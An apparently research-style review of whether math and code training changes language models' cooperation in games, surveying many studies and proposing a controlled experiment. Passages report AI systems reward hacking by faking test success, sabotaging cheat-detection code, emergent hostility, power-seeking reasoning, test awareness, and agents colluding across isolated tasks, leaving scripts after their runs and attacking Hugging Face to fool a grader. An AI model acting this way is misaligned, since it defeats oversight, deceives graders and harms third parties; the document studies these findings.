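At the final checkpoint, the judges agreed on 88% of answers. Between SFT and the end of RLVR, 13 tasks stopped producing power-seeking reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate for the larger, 32-billion-parameter Think model also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The limit on reply length could explain some of these declines. Alparslan and colleagues cut off each reply at 1,024 word fragments, which is short for a model that thinks at length. If RLVR lengthened the model's reasoning, later checkpoints' replies may have been cut off more often before they reached a plan.

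Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking tests on o3 control for more than the Olmo 3 study does. The tests compared how often two copies of each checkpoint broke a promise when the copies differed only in what they believed the grader rewards. A general change in willingness to break promises would affect both copies and cancel out, whereas in the Olmo 3 study it would look like a trend in power-seeking. Cooperation researchers could use the same design by giving two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about whether their partners will contribute. But the tests can't show which part of o3's training made the grader matter more, because there was no second training run with different tasks.

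### Stages in a fixed order

The evidence from Nemotron-Cascade has the same gap. NVIDIA released only one training sequence, in which instruction training was followed by mathematics and then code. The fall of 4.4 points after code training could be an effect of code, of code on top of mathematics, or of any further training on a model whose cooperation had just risen by 11 points. The result might be different if code came first. The intervals given above reflect only variation in one trained model's answers. They don't account for the order of training, or for the chance that a second run of the same code training would have turned out differently.

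Difference-in-differences can't help here because no other lineage continued from a similar checkpoint with a similar amount of training on something else, which a suitable comparison group would need. The prompts also required a rationale from each checkpoint without holding its length constant, so the effect of longer deliberation can't be separated from the effects of whatever else a stage changed.

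These lineages have no control branch. NVIDIA could have made one by copying the checkpoint from before the mathematics training and training the copy for just as long on tasks without formal content, such as translation. If the copy's one-shot cooperation had also fallen by 4.7 points, there would be no reason to attribute the drop to the mathematics and code. If it had stayed at 67%, the formal training would be the most likely cause.

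## Experiments that train the same model in different ways

A control branch, meaning a second copy of the same checkpoint trained on different material, would bring research on models close to a randomised trial. It would also have the advantage that the two copies start out identical, while random assignment of people leaves small chance differences between the groups. If both copies train with the same method and for the same number of steps, any later difference in cooperation comes from the material or from chance during training.

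Chance still affects the results because training usually presents problems in a random order, and a model that learns by reinforcement also learns from its own randomly sampled attempts. Two runs on the same material can therefore produce models that behave differently, so a proper trial needs several runs on each kind of material.

### No direct trial yet

In published work, no one appears to have trained one copy of a model on mathematics or code and another on something else, then compared how the two behave in social dilemmas. Huan and colleagues trained copies of a base model on mathematics, but tested them on other skills. The Allen Institute trained one version of Olmo 3 RL-Zero on mathematics and another on code, but nobody seems to have compared the two in a public goods game. Liu and colleagues measured cooperation before and after mathematical training in DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade,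 but had no copy trained on other material.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studies a related question, how models choose between gambles. It compares Qwen and Olmo models before and after training for reasoning. Training for mathematical reasoning generally made choices more rational and more decisive when the prompt described the gambles explicitly, and had a less consistent effect when it didn't. The paper found no systematic effect of the DPO or RLVR stages and suggests SFT may be the main source of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

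A gamble affects only the player, so these results can't show whether mathematical training makes a model less willing to share. They do suggest that the training makes choices more consistent, which can either raise or lower contributions in the model of choice described earlier.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) tested the reverse direction by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to cooperate and then measuring its mathematics and coding. Its score on the GSM8K word problems changed by one question out of 1,319. On a coding test, the original and fine-tuned versions both solved 83 of 164 problems, but each solved 13 that the other missed, so the true change could be a gain or loss of up to about 6 percentage points. In a public goods game, untrained players raised their average contribution by about a quarter when four of the trained copies joined them. These results suggest that cooperation can change without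 a noticeable change in mathematical skill, but it might still be impossible to improve a model's mathematics without changing its cooperation.

### Training on economics problems

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, tested the suspected cause more directly by training a model on problems with checkable answers and then having it play games. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning used 868 worked solutions from a larger model, and reinforcement learning used 1,800 questions on subjects such as logic, behavioural biases and game theory. Training raised the model's score on 300 new questions from 48% to 63%.

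Two copies of the model then played each other 20 times in each of ten games. The table shows how often they reached a Nash equilibrium in the five games where both players move at once.

| Game | Before economics training | After SFT | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Stag hunt | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Battle of the sexes | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Wait-go game | 25% | 70% | 65% |
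| Duopoly | 15% | 5% | 10% |

The models became more strategic, at least in some games. Across all ten games, the equilibrium rate rose from 59% to 68.5%, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the games were independent. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from two games, the wait-go game and one in which the players take turns.

It is impossible to tell whether they became more selfish. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, and copies of the starting model already did so in 19 of 20 games, so training could add only one more. The stag hunt, a two-player version of the assurance game, has two equilibria, so a higher equilibrium rate doesn't show whether joining or staying out became more common. In a separate test against GPT-4o-mini, the model won all ten of its prisoner's dilemma games both before and after training.

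Zhou and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct final answers teaches a model to plan backwards and to avoid choices that are worse than an available alternative. If so, practice on algebra might have a similar effect. But many of the training questions had an equilibrium as their correct answer, so the model may simply have learned game theory. Training another copy of the model on 1,800 algebra problems would help separate these explanations. The experiment compared the trained model only with the model before training, so it is closer to a before-and-after study of an economics course than to a trial of formal training.

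### Training towards a stated goal

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used SFT to train two copies of GPT-4o on solutions to the same kinds of games. They calculated the best choices for a self-interested player and for a moral one, then taught each copy one set of choices and the reasoning behind it.

The moral player follows a version of Kant's rule that people should act as they would want everyone to act. Leaving aside terms for envy and guilt, its utility is

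U = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if both players acted this way),

where κ is the weight on the moral rule. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 65 if they cooperate and 25 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 10. If the partner cooperates half the time, cooperating yields 37.5 on average and defecting 57.5. If both players acted alike, cooperating would yield 65 and defecting 25. The moral player therefore cooperates when 40κ exceeds 20(1 − κ), or when κ is above one third. Unlike a player with a high *a* in the earlier model, it doesn't count its partner's points at all.

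Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it cooperated 97% of the time as first mover and 98% as second mover after its partner had cooperated, compared with 30% and 31% for people. The 97% figure overstates its generosity, because GPT-4o expected about two thirds of partners to return cooperation and one third to cooperate even after a defection. Given those beliefs and the payoffs above, a selfish player would expect about 46 points from either opening move. Cooperating second is a clearer sign of concern for others or of a fixed rule, since the partner has already moved and defecting would earn 25 points more.

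The two copies also behaved differently outside the games they trained on. Both approved of self-driving cars that save the greatest number of lives, but the self-interested copy said it was less willing to buy one when family members would be at risk, while the moral copy's answer stayed the same.

In a pricing game between two firms, the moral copy set lower prices than the self-interested copy, whether the prompt encouraged collusion or competition. This is hard to explain with the formula. If the payoffs are the firms' profits, a player who asks what would happen if both firms charged its price should prefer a price above the competitive level. But with the competitive prompt, the moral copy priced well below that level. It may have learned a broader idea of moral conduct, including fair treatment of customers, instead of the calculation in its training examples.

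These results suggest that working through payoffs doesn't by itself make a model selfish. Both copies learned from reasoned solutions to numerical games, but the solutions served different goals. Lu and colleagues didn't train a copy on calculations that involve no goal for a player, such as mathematics problems.

Reinforcement learning can also increase or decrease cooperation. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Different copies received different rewards. One reward was the player's own points, another was both players' combined points, and a third penalised defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

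The two moral rewards encourage different behaviour. With the standard payoffs given earlier, cooperating with a defector raises the pair's total from 2 points to 5, so a model rewarded for the total should cooperate even with a persistent defector. The penalty for betrayal wouldn't apply to a model that defects against such a partner.

Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned when rewarded for points. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other two-player games with different payoffs. Like Lu and colleagues' copies, the model was trained on whose outcomes should count, which is not part of a reward for correct algebra.

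### Training on social games and bargaining

A reward for winning is closer to a reward for a correct answer, because a program can check who won without judging how the players behaved. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such rewards to train Qwen3 models on three games with hidden roles. In one, Werewolves, four villagers try to identify two werewolves by talking and voting. The models first learned to imitate winning players and were then trained on wins and losses with reinforcement learning.

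The 4-billion-parameter model's win rate in these games rose from 33% without training to 57% after SFT and 81% after reinforcement learning. In three other hidden-role games, it rose from 39% to 40% and then 54% after the same stages. In a tournament of 17 competitive games, the ratings rose mostly because of hidden-role games. Performance didn't change significantly in normal-form games, which, like the prisoner's dilemma, can be described by a payoff table. The ratings measure winning, so a model could cooperate more or less without its rating changing.

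Some behaviour did spread, including some that was unfriendly. Villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds after reinforcement learning, up from 35% after SFT. Players on the hidden side accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34% of speeches, up from 22%, but told fewer outright falsehoods. A similar shift appeared in conversations outside the games, where the model played an assistant with a reason to conceal bad news. Longer reinforcement learning lowered the share of conversations with outright lies from 47% to 31%, but raised the share with partial lies, such as evasive answers, from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly.

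Accusations that nobody can disprove help players win Werewolves, so rewarding a model for winning makes it produce them more often, as the Price equation describes. Training on algebra problems doesn't reinforce such accusations, because the solutions contain none.

He and colleagues also repeated their main training run. After 180 steps in each run, the original model won 54% of the games it hadn't trained on and the repeat won 38%, slightly less than before reinforcement. Each figure comes from 360 games, too many for luck in the test games to explain the 16-point gap. Part of it may come from the choice of checkpoint, since the original run was reported at the point where it did best on those games. Still, a gap this large between two runs of the same training is a reason for caution about the 4.4-point drop in Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation after code training, which comes from a single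 run. Results on the three training games were far more stable, at 81% in both runs. A cooperation test on an algebra-trained model would resemble the less stable case, because the games would be unlike anything in its training.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to bargain over prices. The buyer and seller each have a price limit the other doesn't know. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, a deal creates $40 of gains for them to divide, and they lose all of it if they don't agree.

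SFT on example negotiations roughly doubled the share of the gains the model took, but the model closed fewer deals. Suppose a model took a quarter of the gains from each deal and closed 90% of the possible deals before SFT, then took half and closed 60% afterward. Its own average would rise from 22.5% to 30% of the available gains, while the total for both sides would fall from 90% to 60%. A harder bargainer can therefore gain while reducing the total for the pair, as a free-rider does in a public goods game.

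Reinforcement learning then did the opposite, making the model close more deals and give up some of its larger share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which was the same for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal worse than no deal. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make models greedier, even when the task is to bargain. One effect of SFT, more even performance across cheap and expensive items, carried over to opponents the model hadn't faced in training. Those opponents were playing the same game, so the result doesn't show whether training a model to bargain would change how it plays a public goods game.

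### Code training with effects outside code

The clearest evidence that training on code can change how a model behaves outside coding comes from training on examples of bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of ordinary questions about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

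Two control copies did not develop the hostile behaviour. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, which appeared when supplying the code meant deceiving the user.

The copy trained on secure code is especially relevant because it was trained in an ordinary formal skill and showed no sign of a broad change in values, but it is still weak evidence about cooperation. The original model already scored zero on the test, which can detect new hostility but not a small loss of generosity. The copies also learned by imitation, not by being rewarded for their own working solutions as in RLVR.

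*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) studied reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. The researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and gave a model information about ways to cheat, such as ending the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. As in RLVR, a program assigned the reward, but it also rewarded false solutions.

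As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing those tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Cooperating with a malicious user differs from cooperating in a social dilemma, and none of these tests measured whether the model would share a pool of points.

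In another training condition, the researchers told a copy of the model that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. It still cheated almost constantly, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75% to 90% lower. Permission had a similar effect in the insecure code experiment, where the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared if the user had asked for insecure code.

Rewards for cheating seem to matter most here, and a model never gets them when the checker accepts only correct solutions. Real training falls somewhere between rewarding cheating and ruling it out, because developers can't find every loophole in advance. If a developer's mathematics tasks have reliable answers but its coding tasks have tests that a model can fool, training on code could reduce cooperation even if training on mathematics doesn't. The cause would then be the cheating, and fixing the tests should remove the effect.

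### Mechanisms that these experiments leave open

Zhou and colleagues' results make it plausible that practice on checkable problems can improve a model's play in games it hasn't seen. The results don't show whether the trained model understands the games better or treats every game as an exercise, because either could raise the equilibrium rate. Telling the trained copies to maximise the group's total, the test suggested earlier, would help to distinguish these explanations.

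Training can also change how much a model values other players' outcomes, as the copies trained towards moral and selfish goals show. But the examples or rewards in those experiments specified the goal, and nobody has shown that a model's concern for others falls when its training material contains only equations or working code. It is similarly uncertain whether training on formal problems erodes habits learned in preference training. The secure-code copy of GPT-4o had been through preference training and didn't turn hostile, but it might have become slightly less generous without anyone noticing.

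MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that learning to exploit a grader can change how a model behaves in other settings. But they didn't test whether a model that seeks reward also tries to maximise its points in a game.

Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare the two versions of their model at equal reasoning lengths, so some of the extra equilibrium play after reinforcement learning may have come from writing more before moving. The reinforcement-trained version wrote long passages of trial and error, constructed the game tree and named equilibrium concepts, while the version trained only by SFT reasoned more informally.

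## What the games measure when a model plays them

Every comparison so far, whether between products, checkpoints or trained copies, is based on how often a model cooperates in a game. That rate can change even if the model values other players' points as much as before. The model may have reacted to the wording, recalled a textbook answer, suspected a test or misread the payoffs.

### Wording and format

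Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had four models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and varied how the game was presented while keeping the payoffs the same. They gave each model a persona in the prompt, describing the kind of player it should be, in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. They also tried a standard, a moralised and a risk-based framing of the game, and several ways of recording past rounds. The table shows the largest gap in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when the model played against a matched copy.

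| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game framing | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain persona and 23.0% with the descriptive one. Ye and colleagues matched the personas in content, but a fuller description may still stress some traits more than others. Few of the experiments in earlier sections used personas, so the framing row is a better guide to how much their results might depend on wording. Chance could explain Gemini's 9-point difference in that row, and each figure is the largest of several comparisons, which tends to overstate the effect. Still, a different framing could move some models by more than the 4.4-point drop that followed code training in Nemotron-Cascade.

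In three of the four models, the same change of persona had a larger effect when the model played a copy of itself than when it played four simple programs. GPT-5.2's cooperation moved by 75 points against a copy and by 27 points on average against the programs. DeepSeek changed more against the programs. Feedback in self-play can therefore exaggerate the effect of a prompt's wording, as it can the effect of training.

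Giving two copies of a model the same prompt removes this problem only if both respond to the wording in the same way. Suppose the untrained copy contributes 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, while the trained copy contributes 60% under both. A researcher would report that training lowered cooperation by 20 points if they used only the first wording, or raised it by 20 points if they used only the second. The average effect across both wordings is zero, but training made the model less sensitive to wording.

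Instructions that seem irrelevant can also change how a model behaves. In HarvestBench, the tractor task described earlier, Brazilek and colleagues told models that their team would be scored partly on morality. Claude Sonnet 5 then drove over about 3% of the animals in its way, but 18% when the prompt also included four bullet points about driving mechanics. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4% to 39%. The bullet points never mentioned animals, and neutral text of the same length had no such effect. With the bullet points, Gemini cited the rule that tractors flatten things in 61% of its kills and morality in 18%, as if it had taken on the role of an operator following a manual.

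### Instructions that name a goal

If the prompt tells a model to maximise its own points, a model that keeps them is following the instruction, and one that contributes has either misunderstood the game or ignored the instruction. Likewise, a model told to maximise the group's total is following the instruction when it contributes. Prompts like these test whether a model can pursue a given goal, and only a prompt without one shows which goal the model assumes. Li and Shirado's prompts named no goal, while the repeated games run by Liu and colleagues asked for long-run points, so the two studies' cooperation rates aren't directly comparable.

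HarvestBench gives an idea of how much naming a goal can affect a model's behavior. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal when morality was on the list of scored criteria and when it wasn't.

| Model | Morality scored | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
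| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The first six models reasoned before they answered, and the last two did not. GPT-5.6 Terra looks like the most considerate model under one set of instructions and ties for the least considerate under the other. When the scored criteria left out morality, DeepSeek wondered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, then decided it wasn't because "the briefing doesn't mention any penalty". It seems to have assumed that the criteria covered everything that mattered. A model with the same habit would probably treat points as the goal in a public goods game if the prompt mentioned only points.

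### Famous games and remembered answers

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model can answer from memory. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 programmed strategies. Their prompt named the game and used the payoffs from a well-known tournament that Robert Axelrod organised in 1980. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They may have reasoned their way to good play, but they may also have drawn on decades of writing about Axelrod's tournament.

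Altered payoffs can distinguish a model that repeats the textbook answer from one that uses the payoffs it is given. Suppose a prompt still calls the game a prisoner's dilemma, but each player now gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 2. Cooperating now earns more points whatever the partner does, 6 against 5 or 2 against 1. The first model will defect, while the second will cooperate even if it is entirely selfish.

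De Melo and colleagues' harmony game had this structure, and the newer models always cooperated in it, so their defections in other games were not automatic. Calling the altered game by the famous name would make the test harder.

Researchers can also disguise a game without changing its incentives. Multiplying the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 by 7 and adding 11 gives 32, 11, 46 and 18. This doesn't change any player's best choice, however much the player values its partner's points, but the numbers no longer match the textbook. A new story would disguise the game further, although it might also change which behavior the model treats as appropriate. Both copies of the model in a training experiment were originally trained on the same textbooks, so memory becomes a problem only if the extra training makes one copy more likely to rely on it.

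### Knowing that it is a test

Brazilek and colleagues wrote two more versions of the morality instructions to test whether considerate models had inferred what HarvestBench measured. One added that the shift was an evaluation and that the models' actions were being recorded. The other added the treatment of animals to the scored criteria. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 19.0% of animals under the original instructions, 10.1% when told about the evaluation and 0.6% when animals counted towards the score. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 7.5%, 5.8% and 0.4%, and the drop from 7.5% to 5.8% could easily be chance.

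If the models had already inferred that animals were the hidden criterion, telling them should have made little difference. Haiku's weak response to being told about the evaluation is harder to interpret. Being tested may not affect how Haiku behaves, or Haiku may have treated the task as a test from the start, since the original instructions already said that the team would be scored.

The models' written reasoning doesn't show what the games measure either, because it didn't always match what the models did. DeepSeek argued in one case that killing an animal was acceptable because it was only a game, yet it spared almost all the animals. Gemini wrote that it would treat simulated livestock with respect, but it drove over more than a third of them.

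Test awareness and reward-seeking could each raise or lower a model's cooperation in a public goods game, depending on what the model infers the researchers are judging. If formal training makes a model better at recognising tests, its cooperation rate could change while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

### Whether the model understands the payoffs

Researchers can check whether a model understands a game's payoffs by asking it to calculate them. In Li and Shirado's game, for example, a model should be able to work out that it ends with 200 points if it keeps its own 100 and two others contribute. But a model can answer correctly and still not use the answer when it plays, as the older models in de Melo and colleagues' study did in the harmony game.

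HarvestBench uses rocks to check whether a model can steer around obstacles. Hitting a rock uses 10 units of fuel, while swerving usually uses 2, and none of the nine models hit more than 1% of the rocks. The models that drove over animals were therefore able to choose a detour. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed this check with reasoning switched off, so Brazilek and colleagues left it out of their comparison of reasoning modes. Turning off a model's reasoning can evidently impair its understanding of a task as well as shorten its deliberation.

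Avoiding rocks still doesn't prove that a model compared the fuel used by each option, because any sensible driver avoids rocks. GPT-5.6 Sol also avoided 99% of hay bales, to avoid damaging them, even though hitting them used no fuel. Brazilek and colleagues raised the fuel used by swerving only as far as 8, because above 10 hitting the rock uses less. Setting it to 12 would have tested understanding better, because a model minimising fuel would start hitting rocks, while one following common sense would keep swerving.

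### Why one cooperation rate is not enough

In the four-player public goods game, where each contributed point returns 0.5 points to every player, three players might always keep their points for different reasons. The first understands the payoffs and gives no weight to anyone else's points. The second gives a weight of 0.5 to partners who contribute and 0.1 to those who don't. It thinks each partner is as likely to contribute as not, so its average weight is 0.3, just below the 1/3 it would need to contribute. The third gives everyone a weight of 0.5 but forgets that the experimenter multiplies the pool, so it thinks a contributed point returns only 0.25 to itself and 0.75 to the others combined.

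Their cooperation rates are all zero, but they respond differently when the situation changes:

| Player | Partners have visibly contributed | Return raised to 0.8 | Return raised to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to others | Keeps | Keeps | Contributes |
| Doubtful about its partners | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes |
| Mistaken about the payoffs | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

At a return of 1.25, a contributor gets back more than it puts in, so only a player that has misread the game would keep its points. The doubtful player can be identified by showing it that its partners have contributed, since it would then contribute too. Training that corrected the misreading player's mistake would make it contribute in the original game. Training that made the doubtful player more trusting would also make it contribute, but for a different reason.

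A researcher can also ask a player how likely its partners are to contribute. The question may influence a person's later choice, but with a model, the researcher can ask one copy and have another play the game, so neither answer affects the other. The model's stated belief may still differ from the one that guides its play. To check, the researcher can tell the model that 20% or 80% of players usually contribute and see whether its choice changes.

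Programmed opponents are more predictable partners, but the model has to discover the program through play. Singh and colleagues found that models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies. Against a program that always cooperates, a player earns 150 points over 50 rounds by cooperating and 250 by defecting. The models may have declined the extra points out of generosity, or they may have feared retaliation, because they could not tell an unconditional cooperator from one that would strike back. In a single-round game where the partner has already moved, the partner cannot retaliate.

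Changing the payoffs shows how much a model will give up. In HarvestBench, Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when swerving took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when swerving took the most fuel, and GPT-5 mini showed no clear response to the amount of fuel required. A perfectly consistent player that gave every animal the same fixed weight would spare them all up to some amount of fuel and none above it. Sonnet's gradual increase suggests that its choices are noisy or that it values some animals more than others.

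There is good evidence that models value some animals more than others. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. The models may have been protecting the farm's property, in which case some of their apparent compassion is concern for the owner's money. Some models also drove over animals when swerving carried no penalty, though even slight concern for the animal should have made an attentive model swerve.

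*ManagerBench* (2025) presents management decisions in which one option brings an operational benefit but harms people. Every model chose that option less often when it would harm more people. With the harm held at 5%, GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models became more willing to cause it when the benefit rose from 10% to 50%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. Those two models may put a very high weight on other people, or they may follow a rule against causing harm without weighing it against the benefit. Only tests with much larger benefits would help to distinguish these explanations.

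### From games to other tasks

It would be useful if cooperation in games predicted how a model treats others in its work. Four models appear both in HarvestBench and in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Cooperation rate in games | Animals spared when morality was scored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 1.2% |
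| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 94.6% |

GPT-4o mini cooperated the most in the games and spared the fewest animals on the farm, while GPT-5 mini hardly cooperated and spared nearly all of them. Four models are too few to rule out a relationship between cooperating and sparing animals, and reasoning probably explains much of why GPT-5 mini spared so many, since it drove over far more without reasoning. But predictions of how these two models would behave on the farm, based on their game results, would have been badly wrong for both.

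Two tests of concern for animals can also disagree. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested models on booking travel, in a task that did not point out the harm to animals. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on HarvestBench. Noticing a harm and giving something up to avoid it seem to be different abilities. A public goods game measures only something like the second, because it always spells out the choice.

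The results for the neighbour's corn in HarvestBench support the same conclusion. Every model took some of it, and scoring morality hardly changed how much, although it reduced the killing of animals by more than 80 percentage points in five of the six reasoning models. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the criterion influenced the models only when the game stopped and offered them an explicit choice. The size of the temptation may also matter. After the first trip, collecting corn from the neighbour's field took 12 units of fuel, compared with 40 for the crew's own field, so taking the neighbour's corn saved 28 units a trip, while killing an animal usually saved 2.

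### Regard for other models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines how models treat one another while they work. The paper defines welfare regard as a tendency to consider another's interests for the other's own sake, which is close to the weight on other players' points in the model of choice. The study tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings. In some, a model directed other agents or designed experiments on them.

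Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most regard, followed by Kimi K3. Opus was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress and to build protections into its experiments, such as a way for the other model to leave. It helped more when it had to give up less to help, and when the other model was larger or expressed more distress.

The first of these patterns is what we would expect from a player that weighs its own loss against another player's gain. The other two suggest that the weight given to that gain depends on who receives it. Opus and Gemini also showed more regard for models of their own family than for others. Games in which a model plays only copies of itself may therefore overestimate how well it would cooperate with another company's model.

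Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured apparent regard. A model might protect another because it has learned that responsible researchers write such protections, without giving any weight to the other model's welfare. The same doubt applies to contributions in a public goods game, but researchers can at least change the game's payoffs precisely and repeat the choice hundreds of times.

### Agents that gave up their own task

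The most striking cases of cooperation come from an unplanned incident. In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on computer security exercises that each agent was meant to do alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program they thought would grade them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, documents agents that risked failing their own task to gain information for the others.

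Some agents set up scripts to report on the grading process after their own run had ended, though a malfunction could have made them fail their task. One reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that setting one up would be altruistic. Hope of a returned favour can't explain that choice, because the agent would not be there to see the result or receive one. The last round of a repeated game also leaves no chance for a returned favour, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost completely stopped cooperating in it.

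But the sacrifice was often smaller than it looks. Several agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated to end its run for an experiment, and others urged it to go ahead. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose such an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. Volunteering would give up 0.02 expected passes and add 2 among the others, so the agent should volunteer if it values another agent's success at least a hundredth as much as its own. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts still expected to pass, and it deleted its script minutes before finishing because the risk outweighed the benefit.

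METR noticed no free-riding, and most agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own task. But the investigators didn't count how often agents refused to take a risk for the group, so there is no cooperation rate to compare with those from games. They had AI systems sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. In that sorting, 97 agents wanted information about the grading program or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning favours. METR did not check the sorting in detail.

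According to i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociology researcher Or Rubin offers three hypotheses to explain the sacrifices. Models may give in to pressure because they were trained to be agreeable, they may imitate the solidarity described in their training text, or training may have rewarded groups of agents for a shared result. The first hypothesis fits the agent that others talked into ending its run, but not those that shared information without being asked. If the third is correct, the cooperation came from reinforcement learning, but from shared rewards rather than practice on mathematics and code.

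## How a decisive test would be run

A decisive test would train many copies of one checkpoint on different material and then give every copy the same games. The design below uses five groups of copies, or arms.

### Choosing the starting checkpoints

The starting checkpoint must cooperate often enough for a drop in cooperation to be detectable. Olmo 3 is an obvious candidate because Ettinger and colleagues released its data, its training code and checkpoints from every stage. But in the long public goods games that Liu and colleagues ran, its Instruct version contributed less than 10% of the time after SFT, so researchers would first have to find payoffs and wordings that make it contribute roughly 30% to 80% of the time. Nemotron-Cascade is an alternative, since its one-shot cooperation rate was 40% after SFT and 67% after instruction training.

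The experiment should run twice, starting once from a checkpoint saved before preference training and once from a checkpoint saved after it. If mathematics training weakens habits learned in preference training, cooperation should fall more in the run that starts from the later checkpoint. A similar fall in both runs would suggest a cause that doesn't depend on preference training, such as better arithmetic.

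The two checkpoints may also differ in how readily they learn. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the success of reinforcement learning to how much probability the starting model already gives the desired behaviour. A benchmark score may not reveal that probability. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. With the same rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. Researchers should therefore report each copy's gain in mathematics next to its change in cooperation. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a smaller fall in cooperation from one checkpoint only meant that its copies had learned less mathematics.

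### The five arms

The mathematics arm receives ordinary RLVR on mathematics problems, and the code arm receives it on programming problems. The factual arm trains on questions that involve no formal reasoning but whose answers a program can check, such as which river runs through a city. The random-reward arm works through the same problems as the mathematics arm, but a coin toss decides each reward. The untrained arm is the starting checkpoint.

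| Comparison | What differs | What lower cooperation in the first arm would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and untrained | All the extra training | The training as a whole lowers cooperation |
| Random-reward and untrained | Extra updates that don't favour correct answers | Further updates wear away earlier habits |
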